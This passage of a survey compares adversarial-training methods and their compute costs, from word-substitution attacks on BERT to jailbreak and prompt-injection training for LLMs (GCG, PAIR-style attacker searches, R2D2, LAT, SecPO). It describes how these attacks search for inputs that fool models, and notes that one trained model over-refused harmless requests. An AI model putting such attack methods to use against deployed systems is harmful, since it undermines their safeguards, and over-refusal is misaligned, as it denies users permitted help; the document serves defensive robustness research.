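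Checking a ready-made example takes one query. If 22.8% work, the developer gets an adversarial example every four or five queries, though making the examples takes additional computation. But training can quickly remove the mistakes that the two models share. If a model classified 94% of the stored examples correctly, as Yoo and Qi's adversarially trained BERT did, a pool of 10,000 would contain only about 600 that still work. Finding each one would take about 17 queries, which is still few, but the developer would find much the same 600 every time. The other model can also be a pruned copy of the target, which is mainly of interest for large language models.

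### Attacks that see only the label

All the searches described so far use the model's confidence to check whether a change has helped. Label-only (or "hard-label") attacks cannot do this because they receive only the predicted label. Deletion ranking gives them almost no information, since deleting one word rarely changes the label.

*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ranks words by importance using only the model's predicted labels. It makes about as many copies of the text as the text has words, masks several words at random in each, and queries the label of each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, and uses the weights to rank the words. Next, it runs a beam search with ten candidates. Labels alone don't show which candidates are closest to fooling the model, so the attack keeps some that are very similar to the original text,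 some that are much less similar, and some chosen at random.

With a budget of 100 queries, LimeAttack fooled BERT on 29.2% of short film reviews, compared with 26.5% to 27.0% for four earlier label-only attacks that used the same synonyms. These rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if it changed fewer than 10% of a review's words. The reviews average 18 words, so an attack could usually change only one word. Testing every such change, with 50 synonyms per word, would take 900 queries. With a budget of 1,000, LimeAttack reached 39.3%, compared with 30.1% for the same search when it tried words in random order.

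*HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces words at random until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the wrong label. It uses the remaining queries to swap the words that are still changed for synonyms closer to the original meaning. Liu and colleagues gave three earlier attacks the same random start, so all four had identical success rates and differed only in the quality of the text. With 1,000 queries per news text, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 15.8% for the best earlier attack.

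The random start nearly always succeeds, leaving BERT with 1.0% accuracy on short film reviews. But in a test on a convolutional network, it changed 39% of the words, so its examples are unsafe for training until the later steps have repaired them. Even then, ten volunteers gave the original label to 87.4% of the film reviews altered by HQA-Attack, compared with 94.2% of unaltered reviews.

Label-only attacks are more useful for testing how well a deployed model resists outside attackers than for training, where the developer has the confidence scores.

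### Retraining on the results

All the query counts above come from attacks on finished models. Li and Yang, and Yu and colleagues, did not use their attacks for training. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 10% of the training examples for IMDB and for MNLI, a task similar to SNLI, then added the results to the training data and retrained BERT. When they repeated the attack, accuracy under attack had risen by 35% and the attack had to change 17% more words. Lv and colleagues did the same with BufferSearch on short film reviews. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 14.1%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 87.9% to 85.9%.

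Both teams generated their examples once, before retraining, so the examples were out of date for the retrained model. BufferSearch still fooled Lv and colleagues' retrained model on about 84% of the reviews that the model classified correctly. Both teams tested their retrained models with the same attack that had produced the training examples, so the gains may not carry over to other attacks. Neither team trained a comparison model on the same number of randomly altered texts, which would show whether the search helped beyond providing extra data.

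One-off experiments also don't show how the number of queries changes as the model is retrained. After one round of retraining, BufferSearch's average rose from 63 to 82 queries per review. If these averages include failed attacks, the number of queries per adversarial example rose by about half, from 66 to 98. This increase would recur if the attack ran throughout training.

Stored records can also become outdated during training, because the table in BufferSearch describes how earlier versions of the model reacted. Outdated records do less harm than outdated adversarial examples, since the attack still checks every altered text against the current model. The search may overlook a synonym that has become effective, but it will not count a failed text as a success. The developer could clear the table before each epoch. Refilling it might not take long, since Lv and colleagues found that records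 from 1,000 texts worked almost as well as records from 10,000, although they did not try this during training.

Saving queries on word ranking matters less in a training loop, where gradients can rank the words, but saving them on testing substitutes is still valuable. BufferSearch averaged 502 queries on IMDB, of which about 215, one per word, ranked the words. If gradients ranked the words equally well, the same search would need roughly 290 queries.

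## A cheap word-substitution attack designed for training (A2T)

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") around this saving, for use in the training loop. It is a modified TextFooler whose searches take about a third as long as the original's.

### How A2T searches

A2T ranks the words by gradient, and the importance of word i is

‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₁, with the gradient taken with respect to the vector of word i.

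A word's score is the sum of the absolute values of the components of the loss gradient with respect to the word's vector, so a word scores high if small changes to its vector would change the loss a lot. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and A2T averages over the pieces of each such word.

Yoo and Qi chose this ranking because it was fast in the 2020 benchmark. For an average IMDB review, it takes one forward and one backward pass, while TextFooler's ranking takes 215 deletion queries.

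A2T then works through the words from the top of the ranking. For each word, it tests up to 20 synonyms (TextFooler tests up to 50) and keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. As with TextFooler, the synonyms are the word's nearest neighbours in a fixed set of word vectors, and A2T looks them up in advance.

A2T's constraints are stricter than TextFooler's. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word, and their word vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The attack may change at most 10% of the words, and the old and new texts must have a similarity of at least 0.9. A2T compares the texts with a version of DistilBERT trained to judge sentence similarity. This model uses a tenth of the GPU memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder and needs fewer operations.

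Ten percent of a 215-word review is 21 words, and testing 20 synonyms for each takes 420 queries. During training, Yoo and Qi stop every search after 200 queries, enough for about ten words if all 20 synonyms for each pass the checks. When testing finished models, they allow A2T 2,000 queries and other attacks 5,000.

### Searching before each epoch

Training starts with one epoch on unaltered texts, followed by three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, the procedure shuffles the training set so that the attack starts with different texts each time. It then attacks texts one at a time until the number of adversarial examples reaches 20% of the training set's size or no texts remain.

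Searching for adversarial examples before the epoch rather than before each mini-batch leaves the whole GPU free for the attack, but the examples become slightly outdated by the end of the epoch.

### What an adversarial example costs

Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, against a normally trained BERT:

| Attack | Total time (seconds) | Time per review (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
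| TextFooler | 17,268 | 17.3 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 | 8.8 |
| A2T | 5,988 | 6.0 |

Gradient ranking alone halves the time and accounts for three quarters of the total saving. The rest comes from A2T's smaller similarity model, fewer synonyms per word and tighter limits, but the timings do not separate their effects.

Attacking all 20,000 reviews in the IMDB training set with TextFooler, at 17.3 seconds each, would take about 96 hours per epoch. Attacking 4,000 reviews with A2T would take about 6.7 hours, roughly a fourteenth of the time. A factor of 5 comes from attacking only a fifth of the reviews, which a developer could also do with TextFooler. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from the faster attack.

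Even that factor is too generous to A2T, because the procedure needs 4,000 successes and not 4,000 attempts. Against the normal BERT, A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews and TextFooler on 85.0%. Dividing the time per search by the success rate gives the time per adversarial example:

| | TextFooler | A2T |
|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 17.3 s | 6.0 s |
| Success rate | 85.0% | 42.9% |
| Time per adversarial example | 20.3 s | 14.0 s |
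| Searches needed for 4,000 examples | 4,706 | 9,324 |
| Time for 4,000 examples | 22.6 hours | 15.5 hours |

A2T's advantage shrinks from 2.9 times to about 1.5 times.

After adversarial training, A2T succeeded on only 12.7% of reviews. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 reviews would take 33 hours and produce about 2,540 adversarial examples, short of the target of 4,000 (20%). Each example would take 47 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for TextFooler, which still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews against the same model. A2T would probably also miss the 20% target on the other three datasets, where its success rate against the adversarially trained BERT was between 11.5% and 15.6%.

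These sums assume that every search takes the average time, whether it succeeds or fails. They also combine figures from different settings. The success rates come from attacks on test reviews with the larger test budgets, and Yoo and Qi give no budget for the timed runs. With a limit of 200 queries, A2T searches would be shorter but succeed less often.

A measured training run suggests that the actual time A2T adds lies between the two estimates for the first epoch. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT on IMDB for four epochs, which took 79 minutes normally and 1,600 minutes with A2T. If three of the four epochs were adversarial, as in the original procedure, each one took about 8.5 hours longer than a normal epoch. Although A2T was designed to need little computation, training with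 it took 20 times as long as normal on IMDB and 12 times as long on short film reviews.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that A2T and TextFooler have different search spaces. A2T fails more often largely because it rejects substitutions that TextFooler accepts. If TextFooler with gradient ranking succeeded as often as the original, which is plausible because the two rankings had similar success rates in the benchmark, it would take about 10 seconds per adversarial example, less than A2T's 14. On this estimate, gradient ranking reduces the time per adversarial example, and A2T's other changes together increase it again. In return, the developer gets altered texts that are more likely to keep their labels.

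Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about speed in *SemRoDe*. On short film reviews, they recorded a generation time of 473 for TextFooler and 2,655 for A2T, and called TextFooler more efficient. However, they ran TextFooler once on 10% of the training data, whereas A2T's original implementation produced adversarial examples for about 20% and repeated the search before every adversarial epoch. Because the totals cover different numbers of examples, they can't be used to compare the attacks' speed per example.

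### Robustness after training with A2T

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on four datasets. They then attacked 1,000 test examples with A2T and four attacks held out from training. One held-out attack, BAE, uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context. The table shows the attack success rate against BERT before and after training with A2T.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
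|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

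Training with A2T worked well against A2T itself, and on IMDB it also helped against every held-out attack. On short film reviews and SNLI it did little against TextFooler, BAE and PWWS. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose by two percentage points, although a difference that small on 1,000 reviews could be chance. Results for RoBERTa were similar, and the only attack success rate that rose was BAE's on SNLI, from 75.6% to 76.0%.

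The large drops for particle swarm optimisation on IMDB and Yelp may partly reflect the query budget. This search averaged about 20,000 queries per success on Yelp reviews in the benchmark, which set no limit, but here it was limited to 5,000. Even before adversarial training, it succeeded on about twice as many short reviews as long ones, so the budget was probably already ending many searches early. A model that only takes more queries to fool would look much more robust under such a limit.

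Some of the gain on IMDB also comes from having more training data of any kind. Yoo and Qi trained comparison models on about the same number of extra texts, made without attacking the model. Back-translation, which translates a text into German and back, reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%. SSMBA, which uses a language model to rewrite parts of the text, reduced it to 29.5%, nearly half the drop from A2T training. On SNLI, though, back-translation reduced the rate only from 53.3% to 48.3% and SSMBA to 51.0%, while A2T training reduced it to 15.6%.

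Across two models and four datasets, training with A2T raised accuracy on unaltered texts in six of the eight cases and lowered it slightly in the other two, both on SNLI. BERT's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and changed by less than half a point on the other datasets. Accuracy on texts from a different dataset also rose in six of the eight cases. The clearest exception was BERT trained on short film reviews, whose accuracy on Yelp fell from 90.6% to 88.5%.

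The choice of substitute words seems to matter. Yoo and Qi also trained models with a variant called A2T-MLM, which uses words that BERT predicts will fit the context, even if they reverse the meaning. With this variant, accuracy on unaltered texts fell in all eight cases, by more than two points on SNLI, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%.

Later teams got weaker results from A2T. Altinisik and colleagues found that training BERT with A2T on IMDB reduced the A2T attack's success rate only from 59.5% to 51.1%, while TextFooler's rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.5% to 92.6%. Formento and colleagues found no benefit against TextFooler on short film reviews, where BERT kept 13.8% accuracy under attack with or without A2T training. This agrees with the near-zero gain that Yoo and Qi had reported on those reviews. The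 IMDB results are harder to reconcile with the large gains originally reported, and make those gains less certain.

A2T may be too weak to prepare a model for TextFooler, much like the fast character-level attack that Jia and colleagues described. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also found A2T less effective than TextFooler against GPT, BERT and RoBERTa models. A2T's stricter constraints are a more likely reason for the difference than the paper's explanation, which is that A2T manipulates gradients instead of words. A2T does replace words, and it uses the gradient only to rank them.

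### The share of the data to attack

Yoo and Qi tested whether 20% was enough by training BERT on IMDB with targets from 0 to 100% of the training set. The 20% target gave the most robust model, and higher targets brought no consistent improvement. They concluded that the exact share matters little and that developers can choose a small one to save time.

The test is less informative about high targets than it seems, because the procedure attacks each review at most once per epoch. With a success rate of 42.9%, it cannot collect adversarial examples for more than about 43% of the reviews, whatever the target. This limit falls towards 13% as the model becomes more robust. Runs with targets of 60% and 100% would therefore attack the same reviews and collect about the same number of adversarial examples. In later epochs, a run with a 20% target might also attack the same reviews and collect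 about as many examples.

The practical advice still holds for the first adversarial epoch, when the attack succeeds often and a low target ends the search early. In later epochs, a fixed number of searches, as in Howe et al., would control the run time better.

### Whether a more thorough search trains a better model

Yoo and Qi showed that training with an attack that takes little compute can make a model more robust, but they did not train a model with a compute-intensive search for comparison. Their results therefore do not show how much robustness, if any, a developer loses by choosing A2T.

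Ivgi and Berant (2021) made a similar comparison in the same year, without A2T, in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. They ran different searches inside the training loop, allowing each the same substitutions and at most 1,000 queries per example. In every mini-batch, half the examples were new adversarial examples generated against the current weights.

The more thorough search was their own best-first search. It masks each word in turn to find promising positions, then tests substitutes there. It keeps tested texts in a queue, ordered by the model's confidence in the correct label, and always continues from the text with the lowest confidence. When a series of changes stops helping, it can go back to an earlier text, which TextFooler cannot do.

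The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classified correctly after attacks by both TextFooler and best-first search, each with 2,000 queries. The figure in brackets is training time relative to normal training. SST-2 consists of short film-review sentences, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Training method | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB |
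|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 80.5% (1×) | 50.0% (1×) | 41.2% (1×) |
| Eight random alterations per text, no queries | 83.3% (5×) | 61.3% (9×) | 60.9% (8×) |
| TextFooler at every step | 84.0% (4×) | 65.3% (28×) | 67.4% (58×) |
| Worst of 1,000 random alterations at every step | 84.9% (15×) | 66.0% (280×) | 68.5% (249×) |
| Best-first search at every step | 85.3% (21×) | 68.7% (216×) | 78.9% (271×) |

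On IMDB, replacing TextFooler with best-first search raised robust accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and made training take 4.7 times as long. The gain was 3.4 points on BoolQ and 1.3 on SST-2. An SST-2 sentence has only about 28 permitted alterations on average, so a simple search already finds most of the adversarial examples.

Part of the gain could come from testing the models with the same search used to train them, but the advantage on IMDB also held against a genetic attack that was not used to train either model. Accuracy under that attack was 81.9% after best-first training and 73.7% after TextFooler training. Against TextFooler, the two models were almost equal, at 84.9% and 84.2%, so testing only with TextFooler would have shown little benefit from the extra computation of best-first search.

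The fastest method in the table adds eight random alterations of each text without querying the model. On IMDB, it achieved about half of the gain from best-first search in about 3% of the training time. It also beat the usual practice of running TextFooler once and retraining, which reached 49.0% and took 56 times as long as normal training.

Generating fresh adversarial examples throughout training may matter mainly for long texts, where a stored set covers only a tiny part of the search space. Running TextFooler at every step instead of once raised robust accuracy from 49.0% to 67.4% on the long reviews in IMDB, but only from 83.5% to 84.0% on the short texts in SST-2. Formento and colleagues also saw no significant benefit from new examples in every epoch when they trained on short film reviews with their own method, which makes the model represent clean and altered texts similarly. A2T's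 schedule lies between searching once and searching at every step, and neither team compared it directly with both on long reviews.

Two other comparisons are consistent with Ivgi and Berant's results, but the attacks they compare differ in more ways. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on SST-2 with TextFooler and, separately, with their own gradient-based attack. At full strength, TextGrad took 3.65 seconds per example and TextFooler 1.03, although training used a shorter version of TextGrad. Training with TextGrad gave higher average accuracy than training with TextFooler across five robustness tests (41.3% compared with 32.2%) but lower accuracy on unaltered sentences (80.4% compared with 88.2%).

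The model trained with TextGrad has the better average partly because one of the five test attacks was TextGrad itself. Two others, BAE and BERT-Attack, take their substitutes from a language model, as TextGrad does. Against TextFooler's attacks, the model trained with TextFooler did better, with 49.7% accuracy compared with 33.9%. The source of the substitutes may therefore explain as much of the result as the thoroughness of the search.

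Altinisik and colleagues compared training with A2T and training with BERT-Attack. On IMDB, BERT-Attack training took slightly less time (1,495 minutes compared with 1,600). The average success rate of four attacks was 63.8% against a normal BERT, 59.5% after A2T training and 52.6% after BERT-Attack training. On short film reviews, the two methods tied at 56.1%. Back-translation, which needs no attack search, reduced the IMDB average to 41.6% with 211 minutes of training and almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews. This contradicts Yoo and Qi's finding that back-translation protected BERT much less than A2T did, though they tested it only against A2T and A2T-MLM.

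## The cost of attack searches in training large language models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 70 times as many parameters as the standard version of BERT, so a query on the same text takes roughly 70 times as much computation.

Training also has a different goal, which is for the model to refuse harmful requests however they are worded, or to resist prompt injections in emails and web pages. Researchers have looked for training examples by using gradients to search over tokens, altering the model's internal representations instead of the text, asking a second language model to rewrite the text, and training that second model to attack.

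### Token search with gradients

GCG, the white-box attack that improves a short string of tokens one swap at a time, takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. This figure comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that compared 18 attacks on 33 models. At that rate, a training run with 500 weight updates and eight new prompts per update would need about 1,330 GPU-hours to generate its 4,000 prompts.

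*HarmBench* therefore introduced a training method called R2D2, which adapts the idea of free adversarial training for images. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts and improves them as training goes on. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Run five GCG steps on each prompt against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, and train on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

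Every 50 updates, R2D2 replaces 20% of the pool with fresh prompts to keep it varied. A prompt that stays in the pool for 250 updates is selected about 11 times and receives about 55 GCG steps, spread over 11 versions of the model. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the estimate for using new prompts at every update.

GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt.

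Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the model had also become less useful, because it often refused harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones. The original tests missed this because they measured usefulness without the chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message.

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned language models into classifiers for IMDB reviews and trained them with Howe and colleagues' pooled version of R2D2. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method used about 3,750 × 10¹² FLOPs per 512-token training example, compared with about 23 × 10¹² for ordinary training. The attack search accounted for over 97% of the method's computation.

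### Perturbing embeddings or hidden states

GCG is slow because its search has to produce real tokens. A continuous attack doesn't have to, so it can use PGD to change the model's internal representation of the input directly. Robustness to inputs that no attacker could type may not carry over to text.

In CAT, a method by Xhonneux and colleagues, the attack takes ten gradient steps to shift the embedding (word vector) of each token in a harmful prompt so that a particular harmful answer becomes more likely. Each shift is at most 5% to 10% of a typical embedding's length. The model then learns to refuse despite the shifts.

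CAT made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to text attacks, including GCG and PAIR. Counting forward and backward passes, R2D2 used about 128 times as much computation as CAT per adversarial example and 299 times as much over the whole training run. The tests covered only 40 harmful requests because the text attacks were so slow to run.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked four layers at once and combined this with an attack on the embeddings. Compared with ordinary refusal training of Llama 3 8B, this method lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from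 63.9% to 61.3%.

On Llama 2 7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and made over 700 times fewer passes. However, it used only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, most likely because GCG can test its candidates in batches. The pass count overstates the reduction in GPU-hours by a factor of about 20.

He and colleagues compared these methods on their IMDB classifiers. The table shows GCG's success rate after training and, in brackets, the computation per training example in units of 10¹² FLOPs.

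| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 58% (3,750) | 35% (331) | 19% (162) |
| CAT | 8% (185) | 35% (76) | 19% (32) |
| LAT | 2% (167) | 10% (66) | 14% (29) |
| LAT with pruned copy and small correction | 15% (140) | 26% (39) | 33% (20) |

LAT gave the lowest attack success rate for all three models. With eight attack steps on Llama, it used about seven times as much computation as normal training, which is close to the rule for images.

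The gap in computation between R2D2 and LAT is probably smaller than the Llama column suggests. R2D2 used 22 times as much computation as LAT on Llama, but only five or six times as much on the other two models. R2D2 searches before each round of training, so the computation per training example depends on how many examples share the search. Llama was trained in batches of four instead of eight, so half as many examples shared each search.

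R2D2 also ran for only five rounds on Llama, and He and colleagues note that more rounds might have made the model more robust. The test attack took only ten GCG steps per review, fewer than R2D2 used in training, so a longer attack might find more mistakes in all the models.

On other tasks, R2D2 did better than LAT. With Pythia as a spam classifier, GCG succeeded on 11% of emails after R2D2 and 29% after LAT. On an artificial password task, GCG succeeded on 92% of inputs before training, 88% after LAT and 4% after R2D2. These inputs have 12 to 20 tokens and the attack adds ten more, so the attacker writes at least a third of the text. He and colleagues suggest that LAT transfers poorly when the added text is about as long as the prompt.

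The password result is a reason to keep some real text in training. MixAT, a method that Dékány, Balauca and colleagues published in 2025, does this by combining continuous attacks with attacks on text.

### Attacking a smaller copy of the model

Even in LAT, the attack accounts for about two thirds of the computation. He et al. reduced the attack's computation by running it on a pruned copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks removed. These blocks hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters. The perturbation found on the pruned copy is then applied to the full model for training.

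The choice of neurons to remove matters. He and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, and removed those with the lowest scores. After they trained Pythia using attacks computed on this pruned copy, GCG succeeded on 33% of reviews, compared with 26% when the training attacks were computed on the full model. When they removed a random quarter of the neurons instead, GCG succeeded on 95%, so training gave almost no protection.

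Removing more neurons also failed, even with the better scoring rule:

| Neurons removed | GCG success, film reviews | GCG success, spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 89% | 76% |

The weaker copy still produces perturbations, but they no longer harm the full model, so it gains little from training on them. On the spam task, pruning a quarter of the neurons improved the result, possibly because it removed irrelevant neurons.

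He and colleagues also left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a small correction to the hidden states at one layer. This and the pruned copy reduced computation by an average of 29.6% compared with LAT. The measured time per step fell by 32% on Pythia but only 13% on Qwen, where estimated FLOPs fell by 41%. Memory use fell much further, from 56 GB to 15 GB on Qwen, which may matter more to a developer with a single GPU.

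The savings reduced robustness on Llama, where GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15%. Cutting LAT's attack steps from eight to six might be a simpler way to save the same amount. By the paper's formula, six-step LAT would use about 139 × 10¹² FLOPs per example on Llama, almost exactly as much as the new method, but He and colleagues do not compare the two.

### Search by an attacker model

Continuous attacks are fast, but real attackers write text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts a text search inside the training loop to defend Llama 3.1 8B against prompt injection. It starts from Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on simple injections made from fixed templates. In testing, the Meta-SecAlign model followed only 1.8% of fixed injections, but 89.1% when a genetic search could make up to 800 attempts per example.

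The new training-time attack is a version of PAIR. For each training example, it runs eight searches side by side for 30 rounds. In each round:

1. An attacker model revises the injection in each search, using recent attempts and their scores.
2. The target model, with its current weights, answers all eight versions.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injected instruction, and suggests improvements.

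The initial round uses templates instead of the attacker model. After 240 attempts, the highest-scoring injection is used for training, whether or not it succeeded. As with PGD, every search therefore yields a training example, but easy examples take as many queries as hard ones.

Over 19,157 training examples, the search required:

| Model | Calls during the search |
|---|---|
| Target (Llama 3.1 8B) | 4.6 million |
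| Judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 4.6 million |
| Attacker (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 4.4 million |

After each search, the procedure also generated one final answer and made nine calls to check it, which added about 190,000 calls in total.

Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Eight of the GPUs updated the weights and the other eight produced the target model's answers, at an average of 71 per second. The attacker and judge ran on Google's servers, so the 288 GPU-hours exclude about two thirds of the model calls. Chen and colleagues do not report what those calls cost.

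The speed comes from running the searches for a whole batch at once. Each weight update used 256 examples, so the full training set took about 75 updates. If all 256 searches ran together, each round tested 2,048 injections and took about 29 seconds.

Chen and colleagues ruled out gradient attacks on text because even the fastest take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, the training set would take about 320 GPU-hours. The eight GPUs that ran the model under attack used 144 GPU-hours, so the search saved only about half of the developer's own GPU time, and the attacker and judge calls may have offset that saving. A better argument for the search is that it produces readable text, as the attackers in question would.

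### Separating the search from the loss function

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss function. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. Here, the good answer does the user's task and the bad one follows the injection. DPO compares the new model with the original, which keeps the new model from changing too much.

The trouble is that the original model is easy to fool. When both models read the injected text, the new model already looks good if it is a little less gullible than the original. SecPO therefore gives the original model the clean text:

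loss = −log σ(β · (g − b)), where

g = log π(good answer | injected text) − log π₀(good answer | clean text)

b = log π(bad answer | injected text) − log π₀(bad answer | clean text)

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. DPO has the same form but uses the injected text in all four terms.

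Suppose the new model gives both answers the same probability on an injected text. The original model gives the bad answer a log-probability 10 higher than the good answer's on the injected text, and the good answer a log-probability 20 higher than the bad answer's on the clean text. DPO computes β · (g − b) = 0.1 × 10 = 1, while SecPO computes 0.1 × (−20) = −2. The weight on the example's gradient is 0.27 under DPO and 0.88 under SecPO, so SecPO corrects the model more than three times as strongly. Using SecPO instead of DPO requires no additional searching.

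The next table separates the effects of the search and the loss. None of the three test attacks appeared in training. Genetic search and TAP, another search with an attacker model, could make up to 800 attempts per example. PISmith trains its own attacker by reinforcement learning and then makes ten attempts. Qwen 3.6 27B trained on stored injections from the Llama run.

| Model and test attack | DPO, fixed injections | DPO, searched injections | SecPO, searched injections |
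|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

The search alone reduced success rates substantially, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. For each model, average scores on six tests of ordinary ability differed by at most one percentage point.

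These tests did not include a model trained with the SecPO loss and fixed injections. This gap matters because the loss adds almost no computation, while the search adds millions of queries. In two sets of fixed attacks against agents, only 0.7% and 1.1% of attacks succeeded against Qwen trained with SecPO and fixed injections, and training with searched injections lowered both rates to zero. We don't know how well the model trained with fixed injections would resist the three stronger attacks.

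Separate evidence suggests that the searched injections are valuable. Chen and colleagues replaced only the injections in SecOPD, a different training method, with the ones from their search. This reduced the success rate of genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%.

### Reusing the search on a larger model

Training Qwen on the stored injections took seven hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, running the search against Qwen itself would have taken nearly 1,000 GPU-hours, plus another nine million calls to the attacker and judge.

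This seems to contradict the finding that stored adversarial examples quickly become outdated, but Chen and colleagues tested the stored injections by running new searches against the trained model, rather than by checking whether the old injections still fooled it. The new searches mostly failed too.

With the DPO loss, genetic search succeeded on 60.9% of examples against Qwen and 29.2% against Llama, so storing the injections may have weakened Qwen's training. With the SecPO loss, the two models' rates were almost equal. The models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, and nobody has run the full search on Qwen for comparison.

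The search for injections also ran throughout Llama's training, against about 75 successive versions of the model. The injections are probably more varied than ones found against a single finished model, which may be why they transferred so well.

### What the defence costs an attacker

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email. Genetic search could again make up to 800 attempts per case. The averages below cover only successful attacks.

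| Training of Qwen 27B | Success rate | Average attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 |
| SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 |

SecPO doubled the number of attempts compared with Meta-SecAlign and made successful attacks about six times as expensive. But only seven attacks succeeded against the SecPO model, so its averages are rough.

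These figures also understate the attacker's work because they leave out failed searches. If every failed search used all 800 attempts, an attacker would need about 325 attempts per success against Meta-SecAlign and about 8,600 against SecPO, or about 26 times as many.

The dollar figures will soon be out of date. With cheaper attacker and judge models, Chen and colleagues could run all 80 searches to their limits for less than $200, or $2.50 per case.

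### Why embedding attacks did not help against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues tried a continuous attack on Llama 3.1 8B before settling on a text search. They inserted ten extra embeddings into each injected text and adjusted them for five or ten gradient steps to make the model follow the injection. Then they updated the model with the DPO loss.

| Position of the extra embeddings | Attack steps | Success of fixed injections | MMLU-Pro score |
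|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text only) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

None of the six versions beat training on fixed text. Ten steps made the model more secure than five but damaged its general ability more. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Xhonneux and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues, whose models became robust while losing much less general ability.

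The test left little room for improvement, which is part of the explanation. Training on fixed text had already reduced the success rate of fixed injections to 1.8%, although genetic search still succeeded against the same model on 89.1% of examples. Chen and colleagues did not try the stronger attacks on the embedding-trained models, so they would have missed any benefit against those attacks. This cannot explain the damage to general ability, however.

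The loss function could explain that. CAPO, a variant of CAT, also compares the new model with the original one. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training became unstable when the original model received the perturbed input, so they gave it the unperturbed prompt. SecPO makes a similar change for injected text, but Chen and colleagues ran their embedding tests with DPO, before that change.

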